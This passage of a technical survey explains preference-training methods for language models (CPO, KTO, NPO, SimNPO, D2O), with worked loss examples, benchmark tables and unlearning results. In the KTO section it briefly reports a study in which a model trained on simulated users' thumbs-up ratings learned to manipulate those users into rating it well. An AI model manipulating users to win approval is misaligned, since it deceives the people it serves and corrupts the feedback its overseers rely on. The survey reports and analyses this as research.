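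Removing either term lowered translation quality. Adding the imitation term to ordinary DPO improved it considerably, and Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO failed on their data because it lacked this term. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024) supports this with a different starting model, TowerInstruct-7B. Over six translation directions, CPO averaged 84.10 on the COMET metric and DPO with an SFT term averaged 84.08. Dropping the reference model therefore helps mainly with memory and speed.

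### ALMA-R against GPT-4

Xu and colleagues trained ALMA-13B with CPO for one pass over the data, updating only 12 million added parameters, and called the result ALMA-R. The table shows average scores on test sets from WMT, an annual translation competition.

| System | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 83.47 | 92.85 | 80.10 | 85.77 |
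| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |
| ALMA-13B | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| ALMA-13B, SFT on preferred translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| ALMA-13B, DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| ALMA-R (CPO) | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

ALMA-R beats GPT-4 when translating from English and is slightly behind it when translating into English. According to a calibration that Xu and colleagues use, when two systems differ by 1.24 points on either metric, human judges prefer the higher-scoring system about 80% of the time. Only ALMA-R's 1.91-point lead on KIWI-XXL is that large.

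KIWI-XXL and XCOMET were also used to choose the training data, so ALMA-R may have learned what these metrics score highly, which isn't necessarily what makes a translation good. Xu and colleagues raise this problem and give several replies. When they retrained the model on pairs chosen with only one of the metrics, its scores rose about equally on both. This is weak evidence because both metrics belong to the COMET family. They also argue that the metrics can't be easy to game, since SFT and DPO on the same data sometimes lowered the scores. That argument is weak too, because CPO may fit the metrics better than DPO does. On BLEURT, a metric from outside the COMET family, ALMA-R improved on ALMA by 1.0 point when translating from English and 0.8 when translating into English.

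The best evidence for ALMA-R is a human evaluation in which four bilingual speakers rated English translations of 400 Chinese sentences. ALMA-R averaged 5.16 out of 6, against 4.86 for ALMA. ALMA-R's translation was better in 37.5% of cases and ALMA's in 22.2%, and the rest were ties. This shows an improvement over ALMA in one translation direction. The raters did not compare ALMA-R with GPT-4, so that comparison still depends on the metrics.

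Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, cast doubt on the BLEURT reply. They studied the effect of using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a translation system and to evaluate it. Scores on related metrics were also inflated, and BLEURT correlates with COMET at 0.75 on individual translations. They tested two other uses of metrics, filtering training data and choosing among finished translations, and expect weaker effects when a metric is used only in training.

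In their experiments, filtering data with a COMET metric usually raised the word-overlap score BLEU. But using COMET to choose among finished English-to-Chinese translations raised the COMET score by 1.2 points and cut BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. ALMA-R looks more like the second case, as its average BLEU for translations out of English fell from 31.9 to 27.0. Xu and colleagues argue that BLEU is outdated for strong models, which can word a good translation in many ways.

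*X-ALMA* (2024) treats the drop in BLEU as a real fault, called over-rejection. When a model learns to reject translations that are nearly as good as the preferred ones, its style can drift far from the preferred translations, with a few real errors among many harmless changes of wording. BLEU fell clearly under CPO, DPO, KTO and two other methods. A new method, ARPO, limits the change in style. It kept BLEU stable and scored highest on two COMET metrics. *CRPO* (2025), which selects translation pairs by both reward and model confidence, also uses BLEURT to check for bias toward COMET, so the same doubt applies to it.

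### KTO: one answer and one rating

CPO needs a better and a worse translation of the same sentence, but chatbot users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rarely come in such pairs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for these ratings based on prospect theory, the account of decisions under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome z as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z_0. In experiments with monetary gambles, the typical person's subjective value was

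v(z) = (z − z_0)^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 (z_0 − z)^0.88 for losses

A gain of $100 is worth about 58 on this scale, and a loss of $100 is worth about −129. The exponent makes each additional dollar count less, and the factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains.

KTO replaces the power function, which is numerically unstable in training, with a sigmoid. The outcome is the log-ratio r = log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which is DPO's implicit reward before multiplication by β. The value of an answer is

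v = λ_D σ(β(r − z_0)) if the answer is good

v = λ_U σ(β(z_0 − r)) if the answer is bad

The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") answers. The loss for one answer is

L_KTO = λ_y − v, where λ_y is λ_D or λ_U

Minimizing it raises the probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones.

### The reference point and a worked example

In theory, z_0 is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Computing it would require sampling new answers at every step, which is slow, so KTO estimates z_0 from the batch. It matches each prompt with another prompt's answer, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased but faster to compute. Training treats it as a constant, so no gradient passes through it.

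In the earlier DPO example, β is 0.1 and training has moved the good answer's log-probability from −40 to −36 and the bad one's from −38 to −43, so their log-ratios are 4 and −5. If three mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 3, −1 and 4, z_0 is 2. With both weights set to 1, the good answer's value is σ(0.1 × (4 − 2)) = 0.55 and its loss is 0.45. The bad answer's value is σ(0.1 × (2 + 5)) = 0.67 and its loss is 0.33. Before training, both losses were 0.50.

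If training had raised the log-probability of every answer by 4, including the mismatched ones, z_0 would also be 4 and the good answer's loss would still be 0.50. The loss on good answers falls only when training raises their log-probability more than that of mismatched answers. Removing the reference point, z_0, lowered a KTO model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5 to 49.5.

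Because KTO scores each answer separately, it also distinguishes two cases that DPO treats as equal. In the earlier table, DPO's loss was 0.34 when the good answer rose to −36, and also when the good answer fell to −44 and the bad one to −51. With z_0 still at 2, KTO's loss on the good answer is 0.45 in the first case and 0.65 in the second, while its loss on the bad answer is 0.33 in the first and 0.18 in the second. The sum is slightly higher in the second case, at 0.83 compared with 0.78.

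The gradient is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is largest near the reference point and shrinks on either side. At β = 0.1, an answer whose log-ratio is 40 away from z_0 gets 7% of the maximum weight, even if the policy is moving it the wrong way. As with the Mallows loss, this protects the policy from mislabeled data but can keep it from learning examples that are correct but hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to work better on clean, consistent preferences and KTO on noisy ones.

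The KTO paper also proves that when people disagree, the best policy under DPO can favor the less popular answer if the reference model favored it strongly enough. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and β is 0.1, B must start out about 58 times as probable as A for this to happen. This is a log-probability gap of about 4, which is easy to find between long answers. With equal weights, a KTO update raises A relative to B regardless of which answer the reference model favored.

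### The default weights are not loss-averse

Later descriptions often present loss aversion as KTO's central feature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but lists default weights of 1.0 for both. *SeaPO* (2025) also describes the value function as capturing loss aversion.

By default, KTO does not weight losses more heavily than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues set the weights on good and bad answers, λ_D and λ_U, to 1 and call this setting "loss-neutral". A sigmoid is symmetric around its midpoint, so with equal weights a good answer and a bad one at the same distance from z_0 get gradients of the same size. KTO still keeps prospect theory's reference point and its diminishing sensitivity to larger gains and losses. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also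 sets both weights to 1. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that KTO allows different weights but uses equal ones in its evaluation.

For n_D good and n_U bad answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5, which gives the good answers at least as much total weight as the bad. When they tried a loss-averse setting on balanced data, weighting bad answers more heavily with λ_D at 0.5 and λ_U at 1, the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 30.5. Doubling λ_D instead reduced it to 45.3. They suggest that loss aversion may still suit tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters most.

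### KTO compared with DPO

The main comparison used Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad answer for KTO, and used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with those in the dataset. After SFT, KTO and DPO performed about equally well. Without SFT, the two did not differ significantly on Pythia, but KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion. DPO without SFT made the models ramble and invent whole conversations, but KTO did not.

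They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. In the table, TydiQA is a test of question answering in several languages.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
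| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K but 5.3 points lower on TydiQA. In a separate test on OpenAssistant conversations, human judges compared each method's answers with the dataset's own, making 214 comparisons per method. They preferred KTO's answers in 72.9% of cases and DPO's in 62.1%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the difference was smaller (65.2% to 60.0%) and not significant.

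Since these answers came from pairs, KTO might have benefited from seeing a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. Two tests address this. In the first, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good answers before training Llama-7B, leaving one for every ten bad ones, and KTO still beat DPO. They raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, so the remaining good answers together had a third more weight than all the bad ones. This shows that KTO can work with few good answers, but the test did not cover training with none. Llama-7B was also a favorable choice, because it was one of the two sizes where KTO had clearly beaten DPO without SFT.

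The second test kept only one answer per prompt from OpenAssistant, which removed 72% of the data. KTO trained on the remaining data had a win rate of 63.1%, against 60.0% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The margins of error are nearly 4 points, so the two performed about equally.

The opposite experiment, training KTO on good answers alone, showed little advantage over SFT. With β at 0.01, KTO averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks, compared with 29.7 for SFT on the same answers.

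### Newer work on unpaired ratings

*Safe at the Margins* (2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO for making a model safer in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and found that KTO's rewards and gradients were unstable during training. It proposes that the reference point, z_0, makes the sigmoid flatten out at the wrong places, and introduces a modified version, KTO-S, intended to correct this.

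Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) changes the loss more fundamentally. It uses the logarithm of the sigmoid to train the implicit reward as a classifier that separates good answers from bad. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains that this loss is an upper bound on DPO's and keeps useful gradients on examples where KTO's would vanish. According to Liu and colleagues' survey of DPO methods, BCO also shifts the rewards and corrects for differences between the good and bad data. Those additions may matter, because when Ethayarajh and colleagues only put a logarithm into KTO, it lost most of its advantage over DPO (last row of the table).

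Other researchers have used KTO where pairs are hard to build. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) applies it to agents playing games such as Werewolf, where two players seldom face the same situation. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to diffusion language models. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the feedback from whole programs to single functions, using the results of running the code. Comparisons with DPO, however, often use artificial unpaired data. *Humanline* (2025), for example, splits preference pairs into single answers and doubles KTO's batch size so that both methods take the same number of steps.

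With real ratings, a different risk is that the model learns to manipulate users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO over several rounds, each time on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users of the latest model. The model learned to manipulate these users into giving good ratings. According to the paper, the cause is flawed feedback, and other training methods would probably produce the same behavior.

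*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) uses a variant, also called KTO, for unlearning. It trains only on answers the model should forget. The reply "I don't know" sets the reference point, but unlike the original KTO loss, this one has no term that rewards labeled good answers. The variant is much closer to NPO than to the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested.

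## NPO: lowering the probability of unwanted answers

Unlike CPO and KTO, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) only lowers the probability of unwanted answers. It was designed for unlearning, so these are the answers the model should forget. The effect on other answers depends on how a language model computes its probabilities.

### Where the lost probability goes

A language model first computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each exponential by their sum. Suppose a model chooses among three one-token answers, A, B and C. With a step size of 1, a gradient step against A lowers A's logit by 1 minus A's probability and raises the logits of B and C by their respective probabilities.

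| Unwanted answer | Before (A, B, C) | Change in logits | After (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the most likely | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −0.40, +0.30, +0.10 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 |
| C, the least likely | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | +0.70, +0.29, −0.99 | 0.78, 0.215, 0.002 |

In the first case, both of the other answers become more likely. In the second, C's probability falls by less than 0.01, but B's falls by 0.075 and A's rises by 0.083. B's logit went up, but A's went up more, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If users wanted B, training against a bad answer the model hardly ever gave has made the model worse.

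Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that lowering the probability of one label always raises the probability of the most likely other label. The effect tends to be stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few outputs and the unwanted output was already improbable. Both conditions are common in offline preference training, because rejected answers often come from other models and the policy would rarely generate them.

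Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in language models by training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of text, including rephrased versions of both answers, answers to other questions and random sentences, and almost all of them fell. Meanwhile, the summed log-probability of the model's top choice at every token rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. The top choices could change during training, so this sum measures how concentrated the policy became, not how likely one particular answer was. Such concentration may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

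The proposed remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer improbable when DPO lowers their probability. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a model given ordinary SFT. After four passes of DPO on both models, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six passes, the figures were 67% and 54%.

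### Likelihood displacement in DPO

DPO has some protection against squeezing. Raising the probability of the preferred answer lowers the other logits, while lowering the probability of the rejected answer raises them. Ren and Sutherland note that these effects cancel when both answers continue the same text, which they do up to the first token where they differ. Negative-only training has no preferred answer to offset the effect of lowering the rejected one.

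Even with this protection, the preferred answer can lose probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it happens even when training on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to variants such as "yes".

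This happens because of how the model computes its logits. It represents the text so far as a vector and each token as another vector, and a token's logit is the inner product of its vector and the text's. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remainder may point toward a third token with a different meaning.

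For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES, from the sums h_w and h_l of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected answers:

CHES = ⟨h_w, h_l⟩ − ‖h_w‖²

Pairs with high scores contribute most to displacement. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing high-scoring pairs from the data prevented this. It also worked better than adding an SFT term, the safeguard used in RRHF, PRO and CPO.

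*DPO-Shift* (2025) finds displacement on held-out test prompts too. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats displacement and squeezing as the same phenomenon and attributes it to the gradients from rejected answers. The two explanations still lead to different precautions. Razin and colleagues' filter removes rejected answers that resemble the preferred ones, while Ren and Sutherland's extra SFT targets rejected answers to which the policy assigns low probability.

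### Gradient ascent and its collapse

Unlearning divides a model's training data into a forget set and a retain set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set alone would do the job, but it usually costs too much. The simplest shortcut, known as gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set by minimizing

L_GA = log π_θ(y | x)

This loss has no minimum, because the log-probability of an answer can fall without limit. The updates don't shrink as the model forgets the answer, either. In the softmax examples, the unwanted answer's logit fell by 0.40 when its probability was 0.60 and by 0.99 when its probability was 0.01. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that many methods of this kind reverse the sign of the learning rate, which loses the convergence guarantees of gradient descent.

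Zhang, Lin and colleagues (*Negative Preference Optimization*, 2024) found that gradient ascent on its own soon causes what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general ability quickly drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish. The quality of forgetting improved briefly and then dropped too, because a model that had never seen the forget set would write fluent sentences, not gibberish.

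### The NPO loss

NPO starts from the DPO loss and removes the term for the preferred answer. Writing r for the ratio π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), where the reference model is the model before unlearning, the loss is

L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

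w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start of training, r is 1, so the weight is also 1. The weight shrinks as the answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model.

| log r | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.01 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| −20 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.013 |

A 50-token answer reaches log r = −50 when each of its tokens has become about 2.7 times less probable. With β = 0.1, r^β is then e^(−5), or 0.0067, which gives a weight of 0.013, so training has nearly stopped lowering that answer's probability. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

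Zhang and colleagues prove how much this slows the collapse in logistic regression, a simple model with two possible labels. Their theorem assumes that the forget set has no more examples than the input has dimensions and that the examples overlap little. The distance from the starting model then grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

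A rough calculation shows why. Once an answer's log-probability has fallen by d, the weight shrinks approximately as e^(−βd). If a step at full weight lowers the log-probability by 1, then after t steps

d ≈ (1/β) log(1 + βt)

With β = 0.1, NPO lowers the log-probability by about 46 in 1,000 steps and about 69 in 10,000. Gradient ascent would lower it by 1,000 and 10,000, respectively. NPO also keeps moving away from the starting model, but so slowly that training can end long before the model breaks down.

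The weight changes the size of each example's gradient but not its direction, which is the same as in gradient ascent. NPO therefore cannot shift the probability it removes from unwanted answers toward good ones.

### Forgetting invented authors

The main test of NPO used *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). It contains profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can have learned about them only from this dataset. Maini and colleagues tested several existing methods, including gradient ascent, and found none effective at unlearning.

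Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). They also trained a comparison model on only the remaining authors. For each question about a forgotten author, they computed the probability a model assigned to five wrong answers relative to a correct one. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model and the comparison model. They counted a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

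This threshold is lenient, since passing it only means the test found no clear difference. It is easiest to pass when the model has to forget two authors, because there are just 40 questions to compare. The general ability score, which the benchmark calls model utility, combines results on the retained authors, real authors and facts about the world.

| Share forgotten | Methods with forget quality above 0.05 |
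|---|---|
| 1% | NPO and some of the older methods |
| 5% | Only versions of NPO |
| 10% | NPO with a retain term, the only method that also kept most of its general ability |
| 20% and 30% | Only NPO with a retain term |
| 50% and 90% | NPO with a retain term, after tuning that term's weight |

NPO's strongest results come from combining it with the retain term, an ordinary SFT loss that trains the model on good examples from the retain set. This term helps with forgetting as well as general ability. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 in the 10% task, forget quality improved, but it declined again as the weight rose to 5. They suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. To forget 50% and 90% of the data, they gave the retain term 5 and 12 times the weight of the NPO term, which kept the utility score above 0.55.

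The main comparison used the epoch at which each method had its highest forget quality. Finding that epoch requires the retrained model, which isn't available in a real unlearning task. Not having it matters less for NPO than for gradient ascent, because NPO's forget quality leveled off after several epochs, while gradient ascent's peaked and then collapsed.

The methods also failed in different ways. Gradient ascent often led to repeated words or nonsense. DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer made the model give that answer to questions about common knowledge. After training using NPO with the retain term, the model's answers about the forgotten authors were fluent but contained wrong facts. A model that had never been trained on those authors may answer the same way.

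### SimNPO and later comparisons

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces two weaknesses of NPO to its reference model. NPO measures forgetting by how far an answer's probability has fallen from its original value, so it pushes down an answer that was improbable at the start as hard as one that was highly probable. The weight also gives no protection in the first steps, because r is 1 for every answer at the start. In the second softmax example, NPO's first step against C would be the same as the harmful step in the table.

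Their method, SimNPO, drops the reference model and uses the answer's log-probability divided by its length, as SimPO does for preference pairs. In its simplest form, with β = 2.5, the weight on a one-token answer is 0.44 if the answer's probability is 0.60 and 0.00002 if it is 0.01, so SimNPO would push down the likely answer A but hardly push down C. Fan and colleagues found that SimNPO came closer than NPO to the retrained model on TOFU, especially on the answers that the original model had memorized most strongly.

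Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared eight methods on TOFU, with the same number of tuning runs for each. The table shows some of their results. "Forgetting" is higher when the model shows less knowledge of the authors it was meant to forget. "Privacy" measures how well the model withstands attempts to detect whether those authors were in its training data. RMU alters the model's internal representations, and gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain term.

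| Model | Forgetting | General ability | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

NPO kept nearly all of the model's general ability, and its low overall score comes almost entirely from privacy. It went well past the retrained model on forgetting, and unnaturally improbable answers can reveal that someone removed them. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one very low component lowers it sharply. Without privacy, the same formula would give NPO 0.68 and SimNPO 0.48. Dorna and colleagues tuned every method only for forgetting and general ability, which doesn't discourage excessive forgetting. SimNPO is the better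 choice if the model should behave as though it had never seen the data, but this table doesn't show that it is better at suppressing an answer.

Newer papers report better results than both NPO and SimNPO. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) claims a better balance than NPO between forgetting and general ability on TOFU. *EvoMU* (2026) reports more general ability than SimNPO, the strongest baseline in that paper, at the same level of forgetting. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), SimNPO with an added term gave the best results on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. In each of these papers, the best method is the one the paper proposes. NPO and SimNPO remain standard baselines, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (November 2026) still includes both.

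TOFU also tests a fairly easy kind of forgetting, because the model learned about the authors in a short round of fine-tuning just before. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) contrasts this with WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that a model picked up during its general training. Success on TOFU doesn't guarantee success on WMDP.

A good score also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Dorna and colleagues describe evidence that unlearned material can return unusually quickly after a little further training, or reappear when developers compress the model by storing its weights less precisely. Some researchers have tried to make the forgetting last. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), for example, combines NPO with training that makes the forgetting less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

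### Unlearning as evidence about alignment

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, cites NPO to support the broader claim that developers should teach models mainly what people reject. Cheng argues that what counts as a better answer depends on context and can never be fully specified, whereas errors and safety violations are separate things that a person can check one at a time. In Cheng's account, new prohibitions never permit what earlier ones ruled out, so the range of permitted answers shrinks as prohibitions accumulate, until almost any remaining answer is acceptable. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive feedback.

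The claim about prohibitions is true of written rules but not of gradient training. Every step that lowers one answer's probability raises the probability of others, which can include answers that earlier steps had made less likely. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training meant to strengthen refusals shifted probability to harmful answers, even though every training example included a preferred answer.

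NPO shows that training against bad answers can be stable enough to use. It is weaker evidence that such training produces good answers, because unlearning has an easier goal. A model can meet that goal even if it invents a birthplace for an author it was trained to forget. In alignment, a model that stops giving a piece of dangerous medical advice has to say something better instead, and NPO's loss contains no information about what that would be. The replacement depends on which answers the model already assigns high probability, which is also why negative-only training on reasoning problems needs a model that can already solve some of them. D2O, an alignment method, addresses this lack of information by contrasting each harmful answer with the model's own samples.

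## D2O and PMPO: alignment from rejected answers alone

Two methods from 2024 can align a model without human-preferred answers. Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O) raises the probability of answers that the model wrote itself. Preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimization (PMPO) can learn from accepted answers, rejected answers or both. When it learns from rejected answers alone, it relies on a term that keeps the policy close to the reference model.

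### The case for discarding preferred answers

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Negating Negatives* that the preferred answers in safety datasets are often harmful. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with human safety labels for both answers in each pair, 47% of pairs contain two unsafe answers, so DPO trains the model towards an unsafe answer in those pairs. Only 37% contain a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

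The preferences are also noisy. GPT-4 agreed with the human preference in only 48% of PKU-SafeRLHF's pairs and 34% of those in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. A toxicity classifier flagged 34% of the preferred answers in one of these datasets and 8% in the other, but the paper's table and text assign these figures to opposite datasets. The higher figure fits PKU-SafeRLHF better, because the classifier flagged 41% of all answers there. If it had flagged only 8% of the preferred answers, it would have had to flag about 73% of the rejected ones.

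This argument has limits. DPO only requires the ranking to be right, and an unsafe answer can still be less harmful than the alternative. DPO also often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, so marking an unsafe answer as preferred doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to produce it.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, draw a different conclusion from similar evidence. In the Helpful and Harmless data, a reward model scored the two answers more than 1 point apart in only about a quarter of pairs, which they take to mean that the rejected answers aren't bad enough. Their method, NEAT, prompts the model to write harmful answers and penalizes them, while also training it to imitate the best answer.

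### The D2O loss

D2O keeps the rejected answer y_l and replaces the preferred one with K answers written by the model, y_1 to y_K:

L_D2O = −log σ((β/K) Σ_i log(π_θ(y_i | x) / π_ref−(y_i | x)) − α log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref+(y_l | x)))

Training raises the first term, which is the average implicit reward of the model's own answers, and lowers the second, which is the implicit reward of the rejected answer. The constants α and β set the strength of the two terms, and both were 0.1 in the main experiments.

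The loss allows two different reference models. π_ref− should be the more harmful one, such as the model before alignment, and π_ref+ the less harmful one, such as the policy from the previous pass over the data. The main experiments used the original model for both. No gradient passes through either, so the choice of reference changes how much each example counts but not the direction of its update. When Duan and colleagues updated π_ref+ during training, the policy became slightly more helpful and slightly more harmful. This also required them to keep a third model in memory.

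Suppose K is 3, the model's own answers have log-ratios of 2, −1 and 5, and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −5. The first three average 2, so the value inside the sigmoid is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.7. The loss is 0.40, down from 0.69 at the start.

Duan and colleagues interpret the average as a reward for a distribution of answers. The loss then becomes a Bradley–Terry comparison between the policy and the distribution of bad answers, in which one harmful answer among the K has little influence. DPO on K separate pairs would also dilute such an answer, but it would give more weight to answers with lower implicit rewards, while D2O weights all K equally. At the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero, the two methods have identical gradients.

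The theorem that D2O's preference probability is an upper bound on the average of DPO's is not true in general. Its proof treats the sigmoid as concave, but the sigmoid is concave only for positive values. For differences of −4 and 0, the sigmoid of the average is 0.12, which is below the average of the two sigmoids, 0.26. The corresponding inequality holds for the logarithm of the sigmoid, and therefore for the losses.

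### What the model's own answers do

Gradient ascent on bad answers soon ruins a model, and NPO only slows the damage. D2O has a shrinking weight similar to NPO's, but it also raises the probability of fluent text that the model can already write, so the probability taken from bad answers can shift to that text.

The effect depends on which model wrote the answers. If the current policy writes them afresh, the upward pushes nearly cancel out on average. An answer that the policy writes 60% of the time gets 60% of the pushes, which leaves its probability unchanged. Answers from an earlier model pull the policy back toward that model, which preserves both its abilities and its faults.

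Duan and colleagues therefore had the model write better answers than it normally would. They added each of eleven "moral instructions" in turn to 14,016 prompts, which gave eleven answers per prompt. The instructions told the model, for example, to avoid dangerous or racist content or to reply with the empathy of a therapist. They removed the instructions before training, so the model learned to answer ordinary prompts as it had answered the instructed ones.

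The model wrote most of these answers before training, although in principle the policy refreshes them as it improves. After 200 training steps, the policy began replacing two answers per prompt, at increasingly long intervals. Leaving out these replacements hardly changed the results.

The counterweight also may not prevent collapse, because D2O's loss, like DPO's, can fall while both kinds of answer become less probable. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this general weakness of contrastive losses "likelihood underdetermination".

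### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF

The main experiments started from Alpaca-7B. Two reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's labels scored harmfulness, where lower is better, and helpfulness, where higher is better. GPT-4, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared each policy's answers with Alpaca's. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate against Alpaca | MMLU |
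|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – | 38.61 |
| SFT on human-preferred answers | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.08 | 33.20 |
| SFT on self-written answers | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.71 | 27.03 |
| Gradient ascent on rejected answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.13 | 38.63 |
| D2O without self-written answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.32 | – |
| DPO, one human pair per prompt | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.43 | 38.61 |
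| DPO, all 297,394 human pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.20 | 37.76 |
| DPO, self-written against rejected | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.40 | 38.64 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82 | 38.66 |

D2O produced the least harmful policy without reducing general knowledge. It also beat DPO trained on about 21 times as many human pairs. The harmfulness scores come from a reward model trained on the same dataset, but D2O also scored highest on a more general reward model, with −1.37 compared with −1.49 for DPO trained on all the pairs.

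The fifth row is the best evidence for discarding the preferred answers. It shows D2O without the self-written answers, where the loss equals the NPO loss apart from a constant factor and the policy learns only from rejected answers. This policy did about as well as DPO trained on human pairs, so the human-preferred answers added almost nothing.

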